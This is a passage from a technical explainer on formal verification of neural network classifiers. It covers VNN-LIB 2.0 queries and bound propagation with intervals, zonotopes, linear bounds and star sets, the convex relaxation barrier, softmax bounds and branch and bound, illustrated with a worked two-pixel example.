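  (declare-input  x2 real [])
  (declare-output fA real [])
  (declare-output fB real []))

(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input  u1 real [])
  (declare-input  u2 real [])
  (declare-output gA real [])
  (declare-output gB real []))

; the square, and the same image for both networks
(assert (and (>= x1 0.4) (<= x1 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= x2 0.4) (<= x2 0.6)))
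(assert (and (== x1 u1) (== x2 u2)))

; f gives label A, g does not
(assert (> fA fB))
(assert (<= gA gB))
```

The answer is sat, for example at (0.6, 0.4), where f scores label A higher than the other label, 0.24 to 0.10, and g scores it lower, 0.24 to 0.30. An unsat verdict would have proven that g gives label A wherever f does. To prove that two networks always agree, the query would also need the case where g gives label A and f does not, joined to the first by "or". Engineers could use such a query after retraining a classifier or after quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits.

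The empty brackets declare single numbers. A real image would be one tensor, with its dimensions in the brackets, and the assertions would refer to pixels by position. The phrase `isomorphic-to` declares that the networks have the same graph but may have different weights. The phrase `equal-to` declares two uses of one network and requires the same model file. Global robustness needs two such uses because it concerns all pairs of nearby images. Both phrases allow a verifier to share its deductions between the networks, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification drastically more efficient.

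A declaration can also name a hidden layer's output so that assertions can constrain it. The declaration must refer to that output by its name in the ONNX file. For ordinary inputs and outputs, only the order matters, so engineers can re-export a network with different internal names without rewriting the query.

Every declared variable has a number type, such as `float32`, the 32-bit format that most networks use. All terms in a comparison must have the same type, and the language never converts between types. The type `real` in the example lets the verifier calculate as if the network used exact real numbers. Many existing verifiers already do this, and their proofs may not hold for the network that actually runs. Roy and colleagues allow the practice if whoever writes the query explicitly accepts this risk.

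### A meaning that does not depend on one version of ONNX

The meaning of a query depends on what the network computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define a "network theory", a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs from a model format. The list includes the number types, a way to refer to the output of any node, a test of whether two models are isomorphic, and the function that each model computes. It also includes the exact meaning of addition, multiplication and comparison, which work slightly differently on real and rounded numbers.

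A query is satisfiable if some choice of values for the declared inputs makes all the assertions true. The functions from the network theory compute the hidden values and outputs from these inputs. If a later release of ONNX adds a number type, the ONNX network theory changes but the definition of VNN-LIB stays the same. Queries of type `real` use a theory with a single number type, in which each model computes a function on real numbers.

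This construction makes the dependence on ONNX explicit but does not remove it. Until someone writes down what each ONNX operation computes, the most important entry in the network theory remains incomplete.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that mechanically checks definitions and proofs. This enforces consistency between the grammar, types and meaning of queries, and gives other researchers a basis for proving that a verifier or translation program handles queries correctly. It does not show that any existing verifier is correct.

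### Adoption in 2026

The new version came with a shared C++ parser that can be used from several other programming languages. The *VNN-LIB Python* package can also convert queries to the form used in earlier competitions. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions. Tools could fall back on the old file when the new one contained a construct they did not support, so the availability of new files is weak evidence of how many tools can use the new features.

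Four benchmarks in the competition's second track, containing 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances, were available only in version 2.0. Five tools solved at least one instance of the benchmark on monotonicity in aircraft controllers, and five did so for the benchmark on a nonlinear model of cruise control. Four did so for the benchmark comparing isomorphic aircraft controllers, and two for the fourth benchmark, which has inputs of several kinds. Thirteen tools took part in the competition, but some may not have attempted this track. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

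### From "still reads stop" to pixel bounds

Neither version helps to decide which images a property should cover. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a classifier recognises a stop sign as long as a person can still read it. The closest available problems are in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, whose largest network sorts colour images of 64 × 64 pixels into 43 classes of German sign. A robustness file for this network needs 24,576 bounds on input values and a disjunction over the 42 other classes. The file contains no description of a sign, and a reader could not tell from the bounds whether the region includes images with stickers, rain or only faint noise.

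Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between objects in the world and vectors of numbers. They write the working system as u ∘ f ∘ e, where e turns an object into the network's input, f is the network, and u turns the network's output back into something meaningful. For the stop sign, e includes taking the photograph, resizing it and normalising its pixel values, and u translates the position of the highest score into the word "stop".

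A proof about the whole program then takes three steps. The first is to verify a property of f, for instance that one score stays highest in a box. The second is to show that this implies the desired property of u ∘ f ∘ e, such as that the sign still reads "stop". The third is to show that this makes the surrounding program behave correctly, for instance that the car brakes. VNN-LIB covers only the first step. If the file leaves out the normalisation, the verifier may prove a true statement about the wrong images, and nothing in the verdict will show the mistake.

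Even a correct translation can change the property. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Listing the two values as alternatives is exact, but verification requires much more computation as the number of alternatives grows. Authors therefore usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that have no meaning. Boxes around photographs likewise include values between the discrete brightness levels a pixel can take.

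Higher-level languages automate part of the translation. In Vehicle, a language that Cordeiro and colleagues discuss, the user can define what counts as a valid image, what it means for the network to prefer a label, and how large a perturbation may be. The user can then write robustness as a short statement beginning with "for all" and apply it to every image in a data file. A compiler turns the statement into queries for a verifier, and can also turn it into a training objective or an Agda statement for a proof about the larger program. Vehicle also checks tensor dimensions before verification starts.

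CAISAR, a platform with its own specification language, can also refer to data files. It works with more verifiers than Vehicle does, but its types cannot record the dimensions of the inputs. In early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no language other than Vehicle that supported translating between the objects in a problem and the numbers the network uses.

These languages prevent mistakes such as a wrong negation or a missing bound, but they do not define which images still read "stop". The Vehicle specification for MNIST that Cordeiro and colleagues print again defines the permitted images as those in which no pixel changes by more than ε.

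One competition benchmark uses a generative network to learn the permitted changes from data instead of defining them directly. The network, which is attached to an MNIST classifier, takes an image and a few numbers describing a change, here a shear that slants the digit, and produces the altered image. The property file fixes the original image and puts small bounds on these numbers. An unsat verdict then covers every image that the generative network can produce within those bounds. Whether these include the slanted digits that people write depends on how well the network learned the shear, which the verifier does not check.

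## Bounding the outputs: boxes, zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets

A property file gives the verifier an input region and a condition on the scores. To check the condition without examining every linear piece of the network, most verifiers compute an enclosure, a simple set that contains every output the region can produce. They build it layer by layer, enclosing all the values each layer can take. If the final set lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the property holds. If it crosses the boundary, the result is inconclusive, as with any relaxation.

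This procedure is based on abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) formulates it by giving each operation of the network an abstract transformer, which works on sets. The transformer must be sound, meaning that the set it returns contains the operation's result for every point in the set it receives. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so the method can treat each layer separately. Methods differ in the kind of set they use, which determines how much precision they lose at each layer and how long they take.

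### Intervals

The simplest enclosure is a box, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. If a layer's input x lies in a box with centre m and half-widths r, then Wx + b lies in a box with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU is non-decreasing, so the verifier applies it to both bounds. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which also makes interval bounds attractive for training.

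In the two-pixel network, the difference d = x1 − x2 ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The second neuron's input, d − 0.1, ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1. The lowest margin in this box is −0.06, at h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.1, a pair that no input can produce. The true minimum is 0.04.

Boxes ignore all dependencies between neurons' values, and the loss of precision grows with depth. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, illustrate set propagation with a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees. If the input set is an upright square, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. Eight such rotations return every point to its starting place, but the box that a verifier computes layer by layer ends up 16 times as wide as the original square.

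### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

The tighter methods all start from the graph of ReLU at a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between l and u. A stable neuron needs no relaxation. For an unstable neuron, l < 0 < u, and the graph consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with corners at these three points.

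The upper edge joins (l, 0) to (u, u), so its slope is u/(u − l) and its equation is

y = u(z − l)/(u − l).

The two lower edges are y = 0 and y = z. Some methods can handle only one lower line, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the choices as y = αz for any α between 0 and 1. All these lines are sound because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

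The triangle has area −lu/2, so halving both l and u reduces it to a quarter. Tight ranges in the early layers are therefore very important, because loose ones enlarge every triangle that follows. For the first neuron of the two-pixel network, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, and the upper line is 0.5d + 0.1. For the second, l = −0.3 and u = 0.1, and the upper line is 0.25(d − 0.1) + 0.075, which simplifies to 0.25d + 0.05.

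### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with each factor βᵢ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the zonotope's centre and the vectors gᵢ are its generators. A box is a zonotope with one generator per coordinate. Koller and colleagues describe a zonotope as the "shadow" of a cube, because the factors range over a q-dimensional cube, which the formula projects into the space of neurons.

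An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly, turning the centre c into Wc + b and each generator g into Wg. A neuron's range is also quick to compute, since it extends on either side of the centre by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's generator entries. Because several neurons depend on the same factors, a zonotope preserves linear relationships between them, and the eight rotations return exactly the original square.

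An unstable ReLU does cause a loss. The set has to remain a zonotope, so the verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines, the upper edge of the triangle and the line with the same slope through the origin. One new factor β describes the position between them:

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μβ, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

In the two-pixel network, x1 = 0.5 + 0.1β₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.1β₂, so d = 0.1β₁ − 0.1β₂. The ReLU formula gives h1 = 0.5d + 0.05 + 0.05β₃ and h2 = 0.25d + 0.0125 + 0.0375β₄. Subtracting them yields

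margin = 0.0775 + 0.025β₁ − 0.025β₂ + 0.05β₃ − 0.0375β₄.

The lowest value is 0.0775 − 0.1375 = −0.06, which coincidentally matches the interval result. The false minimum has a different cause here. At d = −0.2, the lower line of the strip allows h1 to be as low as −0.1, although a ReLU output cannot be negative. The zonotope's upper bound on the margin is 0.215, which is tighter than the interval bound of 0.24 but still above the true maximum of 0.14.

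The amount of computation grows with the number of generators. If every pixel of an MNIST image can change, the zonotope starts with 784 generators, and each unstable neuron adds another. The computations are matrix operations, though, which run well on graphics processors. Two tools in the 2026 competition, CORA and PyRAT, build on zonotopes.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two closely related methods, do not require the two lines to be parallel. Each neuron gets one upper and one lower line, and the lower line can have any of the slopes α. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) places DeepPoly in the tradition of general polyhedra, which Cousot and Halbwachs introduced into program analysis in 1978. A general polyhedron can need a very large number of constraints, and DeepPoly limits that number.

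The verifier uses the lines in a backward pass, starting from the margin. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Where a weight is positive, a smaller output lowers the margin, so the verifier replaces the ReLU with its lower line. Where a weight is negative, it uses the upper line. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is an affine function of the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Substituting the layer's weights and constants turns the bound into an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, and the verifier repeats the step there. When the pass reaches the pixels, the formula w·x₀ − ε‖w‖₁ gives the lowest value over the L∞ ball.

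For the two-pixel network, h1 has a positive weight and h2 a negative one, so

0.04 + h1 − h2 ≥ 0.04 + αd − (0.25d + 0.05) = −0.01 + (α − 0.25)d.

Since d ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the margin is at least −0.01 − 0.2|α − 0.25|. This bound is −0.06 for α = 0 and −0.16 for α = 1. The slope α = 0.5, which corresponds to the parallel lines of the zonotope, also gives −0.06. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives −0.01 because the two terms in d cancel. Converting each neuron to an interval along the way would have lost this cancellation.

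Every line requires its neuron's range [l, u], which the verifier computes in the same way, by treating the neuron as the output of a shorter network. In a network with L layers, these passes cover about L²/2 layer steps in total, and the passes for a wide layer involve large matrices. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that networks can have millions of neurons, so each bound must take little compute. They also place the methods in one framework. The 2018 verifiers DeepZ, Fast-Lin and Neurify use a lower line parallel to the upper one, and CROWN and DeepPoly achieve better results by dropping that restriction.

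### Optimising the slopes

A simple rule is to choose the α that minimizes the area between the two lines, which gives α = 1 when u > −l and α = 0 when u < −l. The rule treats each neuron separately, and for the first neuron of the example it leaves a tie between the values −0.06 and −0.16. The best slope for that neuron is 0.25, because the second neuron's upper line has that slope.

α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and searches for better ones by gradient ascent. It computes the bound in a backward pass, calculates how the bound would change with each α, moves every α a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and pulls it back if it leaves the range from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound rises by 0.2 per unit of α below 0.25 and falls at the same rate above it, so the search settles near 0.25 from either side. Every α in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so the verifier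 can stop at any time and keep the best result. This differs from training, where gradient steps may lead to a bad network. Here a bad step only wastes time.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN optimises the ranges of the hidden neurons together with the final bound. SuperSimple, a much simpler competition entrant, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. Its developer submitted it as a baseline to identify which competition problems need nothing more elaborate.

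*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why such bounds are loose: functional loss, which comes from using poor lines over a given set of neuron inputs, and geometric loss, which comes from using a set that is too large. The paper shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss within a layer, because for every weighted sum of ReLU outputs, the best slopes reach the exact minimum over the box of neuron inputs. The remaining loss comes from the box. In the two-pixel network, the second neuron's input is always exactly 0.1 less than the first's, so the possible pairs form a line segment, but the lines have to be valid for the whole rectangle around it.

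Geometric loss is especially severe for L2 balls. A box around an L2 ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre, or 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. SDP-CROWN intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually tilts this ellipsoid, and an axis-parallel ellipsoid that encloses the tilted one can be far wider in some directions. Chiu and colleagues later kept the tilted shape and optimised the lines for it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without special regularisation, they report improvements in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

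### Star sets and ImageStars

A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its factors satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely from −1 to 1:

{ c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : Cβ ≤ d }.

Here d is a vector of constants. Koller and colleagues define constrained zonotopes in nearly the same way, as a cube of factors cut by inequalities. They note that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope, whereas an ordinary zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. An affine layer changes only the centre and the generators, so this step is again exact.

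At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star in two. One part gets the inequality z ≤ 0 and the output 0, and the other gets z ≥ 0 and the output z. This loses no precision, but the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. The approximate method keeps a single star, adds a factor for the neuron's output, and writes the three sides of the triangle as inequalities. The star therefore keeps both lower edges of the triangle, whereas linear bounds use only one lower line.

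An ImageStar stores the centre and the generators as images instead of long vectors. A convolutional layer applies its filter to the central image and to each generator image, and adds its bias only to the centre, so the verifier doesn't have to write the convolution as one huge matrix. When only a few pixels can change, the ImageStar needs few generator images.

Computing a neuron's range takes more work with a star set than with a zonotope. A zonotope requires only a sum of absolute values, while a star requires solving two linear programs per neuron, one for each bound. A linear program minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. NNV, a star-set tool in the competition, therefore tries less computationally demanding methods first. It samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then tries a relaxed approximation, then an approximation that uses zonotopes as a preliminary filter,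 and runs the exact analysis last.

Besides a verdict, exact stars give the complete set of counterexamples. Every output star has the same factors as its input, so the inequality "margin ≤ 0" translates directly into a condition on the pixels. For the two-pixel network with the tripled weight, this condition gives the entire triangle of counterexamples, d ≥ 0.17. NNV can compute and display such sets.

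The approximate star gives −0.01 for the original network. The table shows the false combination of values behind each negative bound.

| Enclosure | Lowest margin | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.06 | h1 = 0, h2 = 0.1 |
| Zonotope | −0.06 | d = −0.2, h1 = −0.1, h2 = 0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −0.06 | d = 0.2, h1 = 0, h2 = 0.1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.16 | d = −0.2, h1 = −0.2, h2 = 0 |
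| Linear bounds, α = 0.25 | −0.01 | any d, for example d = 0, h1 = 0, h2 = 0.05 |
| Star set with triangles | −0.01 | d = 0, h1 = 0, h2 = 0.05 |
| Exact star sets | 0.04 | any d ≤ 0, a real minimum |

### The convex barrier

The best linear bound and the approximate star both give −0.01 because they relax the neurons one at a time. At d = 0, the first neuron's triangle allows h1 = 0 and the second's allows h2 = 0.05, so no method of this kind can exclude the pair.

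Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that no method in their framework can do better than the linear program containing all the triangles. The framework includes every method that replaces each ReLU separately with linear bounds. Several researchers had instead worked with the dual problem, which maximises a lower bound on the margin directly. The same limit applies there because both problems have the same optimum.

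To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs, including those for the range of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested at an L∞ radius of 0.1. An attack showed that its robust error, the share of test images that it misclassifies or for which a counterexample exists, was at least 15.86%. A fast method with linear bounds proved that the robust error was at most 71.34%, and the full linear programs lowered this bound to 61.59%. An exact solver, limited to an hour per problem, lowered it to 34.37%, so for more than a quarter of the test images it found a proof that the best possible combination of triangles could not give.

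The gap was much smaller for networks trained with such a relaxation. For one of these, the exact robust error at the same radius was 14.45%, and the full linear programs gave a bound of 17.24%. The barrier therefore depends on both the network and the method, and it does not rule out proofs for networks trained to account for it.

Salman and colleagues name several causes of the looseness. The relaxation treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently, errors in the early ranges accumulate with depth, and every unstable neuron loosens the result a little more. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It describes a neuron's output as a function of all its inputs rather than only their weighted sum z. On standard test networks, a fast algorithm using this relaxation beat the best result possible with triangles.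 The relaxation makes no difference in the two-pixel network, because at the centre of the square it still allows h1 = 0 together with h2 = 0.05.

### Relaxing neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the joint values of several neurons. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) defines it as the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing a given set) of the inputs and outputs of a group of neurons in one layer. In the two-pixel network, the triple (d, h1, h2) follows a path of three straight segments joining the points (−0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The lowest margin on the convex hull of this path is 0.04, at one of these points, so the property is proven.

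Computing the whole hull is unnecessary here. The second neuron's input is always smaller than the first's, so h2 ≤ h1 for every image. Adding this inequality to the triangles removes the false point at h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.05 and raises the bound to 0.04. An inequality that holds for all values the network can produce but excludes part of the relaxed set is called a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane techniques. GCP-CROWN includes general cutting planes in bound propagation, so that graphics processors can handle them, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases the verifier has already proven during its search.

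Computing the convex hull of all neurons in a large layer takes too much computation, so practical methods choose small groups. The k-ReLU method combines at most k unstable neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the choice of variables also matters. Their example is the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Because this network has only one unstable neuron, k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation. A relaxation that also includes the stable value x2 gives exactly 1. Single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum.

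For a network with one hidden layer, the convex hull of the whole layer gives the exact minimum margin, because the margin is a linear function of the layer's outputs and reaches its minimum at a point that some input produces. Mao and colleagues proved that the hull can give an inexact minimum for deeper networks, even with unlimited computing power. In their example, the first hidden layer maps a square to a triangle with two attached line segments that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The convex hull includes the midpoint of these two points, (1, 1), which no input produces. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but it equals 0 at (1, 1). Larger weights in the last layer make the error arbitrarily large.

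Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem either. For any fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which relaxing that share together fails. They separate the two parts of the earlier example with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, adding enough of them that no group of layers relaxed together includes both parts. They therefore propose the name "universal convex barrier". They checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

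The theorem concerns the worst case, so multi-neuron relaxations can still help. Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network that the full-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction has no practical use because it requires knowing the exact bounds already. A more useful result concerns verifiers that split a problem into cases. Under the worst splitting order, such a verifier never needs more cases with the full-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. Whether this saves time on real networks depends on how long each relaxation takes to compute, which the theorem does not cover.

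### Discarding inputs already proven safe

A bound that fails to verify the whole input region may still verify part of it. *Out of the Shadows*, the basis of recent versions of CORA, uses the factors of a zonotope to find such a part. The input factors remain as the zonotope passes through the network, and each unstable neuron only adds a new factor. The verifier can therefore turn a condition on the outputs into a condition on the input factors by assuming the worst values for the added factors.

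In the two-pixel network, the worst values are β₃ = −1 and β₄ = 1, and the zonotope's margin becomes −0.01 + 0.025(β₁ − β₂), or −0.01 + 0.25d. It can be zero or negative only if d ≤ 0.04, so every image with a larger d is safe and a second pass only has to consider the rest of the square. If this pass makes full use of the new inequality, the input of the second neuron is at most 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, so this neuron is always inactive. The first neuron's input range shrinks to [−0.2, 0.04], so its lines have slope 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. The margin is then at least 0.04 − 0.2/6 ≈ 0.007, which proves the property without dividing the region into cases.

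The refined set still contains every unsafe input, which is enough for a proof, but it leaves out some safe inputs and so no longer encloses everything the network can output. The refinement stalls on harder problems, so Koller and colleagues combine it with splitting. They carry out all steps as matrix operations so that a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

*Clip-and-Verify* applies a similar idea to linear bounds. A slope that gives a poor bound over the whole region can still be useful for part of it. With α = 1, the bound in the example is −0.01 + 0.75d, which reaches −0.16 at one end but is positive for every d above about 0.013. The framework uses such inequalities to remove proven parts of the region and to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. The α,β-CROWN team added it in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*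 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the team's statement that it can reduce problem size and running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural controllers. This figure is for control problems, not image classifiers.

Other recent work adapts zonotopes to compare two runs of a network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to global robustness. To support the new queries in VNN-LIB 2.0, PyRAT's developers used zonotopes that relate several inputs and networks.

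### Max pooling

A max-pooling neuron returns the largest of several values z₁, …, z_k with ranges [lᵢ, uᵢ]. If one value's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the neuron always outputs that value. Otherwise a verifier needs a relaxation. Intervals are easy to compute and give the neuron's exact range, from the largest lᵢ to the largest uᵢ.

Linear bounds need planes instead. The maximum can exceed the largest lower bound by at most the sum of all the increases zᵢ − lᵢ, which gives

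max zᵢ ≤ (largest lᵢ) + Σ(zᵢ − lᵢ).

The corresponding lower bound is (largest uᵢ) − Σ(uᵢ − zᵢ). For two values between 0 and 1, these formulas place the maximum between z₁ + z₂ − 1 and z₁ + z₂. When both values are 1, the upper plane allows 2, which is looser than the interval's upper bound of 1. Salman and colleagues point out that linear bounds of this type are not the tightest convex relaxation of max pooling, whereas the triangle is the tightest for a ReLU. The tightest convex lower bound is the maximum function itself, which star sets can include by requiring the output to be at least as large as every input.

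A verifier can also rewrite the maximum with ReLUs, as in the network of Mao and colleagues. It can then use any ReLU technique, including cutting planes, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Average pooling is an affine map and causes no loss of precision.

### Softmax and attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes three vectors for each patch i, a query Qᵢ, a key Kᵢ and a value Vᵢ. In the notation of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on text models with the same mechanism, an attention head with vectors of dimension d_h computes

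a_ij = Qᵢ·K_j/√d_h, then s_ij = softmax_j(aᵢ), then oᵢ = Σ_j s_ij V_j.

The softmax turns the scores aᵢ into positive weights that sum to 1 by dividing each exponential e^(a_ij) by the sum of the exponentials. Many classifiers also end with a softmax, but verifiers can leave that one out because it does not change the order of the scores.

The dot product is the first difficulty. In a ReLU network, one factor of every multiplication is a fixed weight, but queries and keys both depend on the image. A product xy is not piecewise linear, so splitting on the signs of neurons never makes it exact. To bound it, suppose x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y. Then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

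xy ≥ l_x·y + l_y·x − l_x·l_y.

This is a plane below the product, and the upper bounds of x and y lead to planes above it in the same way. If both factors range from −1 to 1, the planes allow any value between −1 and 1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. Each score is a sum of d_h such products, and their errors can accumulate. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes planar bounds for attention to earlier work and says they may be too loose for real-world models.

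A verifier can bound the softmax one operation at a time. The exponential function is convex, so over the input range any tangent lies below it and the chord between the endpoints lies above it. The reciprocal of a positive sum is also convex and can be bounded the same way. However, bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives loose bounds. For two scores between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of e/(2/e) ≈ 3.7 on a weight, although a weight cannot exceed 1. Writing the first weight as 1/(1 + e^(a₂ − a₁)) expresses it in terms of the score difference alone, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, approximately 0.12 to 0.88.

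*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) also works with differences of scores. It uses polynomial zonotopes, whose generators can be multiplied by products of factors such as β₁β₂. These sets can represent the product of two uncertain quantities exactly. The softmax weights also keep their common factors, so the verifier can account for one weight falling when another rises. Tests with 200,000 samples per configuration found no violation of the bounds. The paper states that the literature contained no sound treatment of softmax for sets, which is hard to reconcile with the softmax relaxations that the ReLU-catalyzed paper lists, or with PyRAT, whose developers describe support for softmax and transformers.

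*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* adds constraints to polynomial zonotopes but still has to bound softmax and layer normalisation conservatively, using new factors that are not linked to the existing ones. Its synthetic experiments include a two-layer transformer with 1,218 parameters. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, still far fewer than the competition's VGG16.

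## Reaching a definite answer: attacking, bounding and splitting

A single bound can be inconclusive, so complete verifiers run several methods in turn, starting with those that need the least computation, and stop as soon as one gives a definite answer. Suppose the image is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship and the region is the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 around it.

### From the label to the first bounds

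The verifier first runs the network on the unaltered photograph. If the network doesn't label it "ship", the photograph is a counterexample and verification ends.

The next step is an attack, because a single counterexample also ends the work. Projected gradient descent starts at a random point in the region and repeats the step

x ← clip(x − η · sign(∇m(x))).

Here m is the margin against a rival class, and the gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value moves by the same step size η. The clip function moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest end of that range.

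In the two-pixel network with the tripled weight, an attack might start at (0.58, 0.45), where the margin is 0.08. The margin falls as x1 grows and x2 shrinks, so a step with η = 0.05 leads to (0.63, 0.40). Clipping this point to the square gives (0.6, 0.4), a counterexample with a margin of −0.06. Only starting points in the last piece, an eighth of the square, lead to this counterexample, so attacks restart from many random points. The chance that twenty restarts all fail is still about 7%.

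If the attack fails, the verifier uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the margin against each of the nine rival classes, then optimises the bounds' slopes with α-CROWN. It drops every rival whose bound is positive. In the two-pixel network, the best bound at this stage is −0.01, which is too low to prove robustness.

SuperSimple, the competition baseline, stops here. In the main track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs, according to Ladner and colleagues. The comparison overstates the benefit of further search, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on fewer benchmarks. Still, attacks seem to find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, while most proofs need more than one round of bounds.

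The share of solved problems that require splitting varies a lot between networks. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on six sets of image problems and separated the proofs that required splitting from the problems solved before splitting began. Splitting accounted for 19 of the 59 problems solved on a CIFAR-10 network and 116 of the 129 solved on a network for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

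### The branch-and-bound loop

Verifiers handle the remaining problems with branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For ReLU networks, the verifier usually defines a case by choosing certain neurons and assuming that each one's input is either positive or negative.

```
verify(network, image x0, region D, label c, time limit)
    if the network does not give x0 the label c:
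        return sat with x0
    search D for a counterexample with PGD
    if the search succeeds: return sat with the counterexample
    if the CROWN bound is positive: return unsat
    if the α-CROWN bound is positive: return unsat

    open cases = { the whole problem, no neuron fixed }
    while there are open cases:
        if the time is up: return timeout
        remove a case from the list
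        compute a lower bound on the margin in this case
        if the bound is positive: continue with the next case
        if no unstable neuron is left:
            solve the case exactly with a linear program
            if it contains a counterexample: return sat with it
        else:
            choose an unstable neuron with input z
            add the case with z ≤ 0 and the case with z ≥ 0
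    return unsat
```

The loop is sound because every image in D has either z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, so proofs for both cases cover the parent. It is complete because a path of cases splits each unstable neuron at most once. After the last split, no relaxation is left, so the margin is an affine function and a linear program finds its exact minimum.

With U unstable neurons, the tree can still have 2^U leaves, so the method is useful only if most cases become provable after a few splits. Ren and colleagues measured how steadily the bounds improve in α,β-CROWN. On four of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, more than 97% of the paths from the root to a leaf had no fall in the bound. On the fifth, the figure was 72.3%. The bound can fall because the verifier optimises the slopes again after each split and may end up with worse ones.

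Ren and colleagues used this regularity to skip cases. Their program BMiner fixes several neurons at once, in growing steps, until the bound becomes positive, instead of checking a path one split at a time. It then uses binary search to find the earliest provable case on the path. A second version predicts that position from how fast the bound rises. On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, the two versions reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

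### Finishing the two-pixel proof

One split, on the first neuron, completes the proof for the original two-pixel network. That neuron's input is d = x1 − x2, so the two cases are d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0.

If d ≤ 0, the first neuron is inactive. The second neuron's input, d − 0.1, is at most −0.1, so this neuron is inactive too, and the margin is exactly 0.04.

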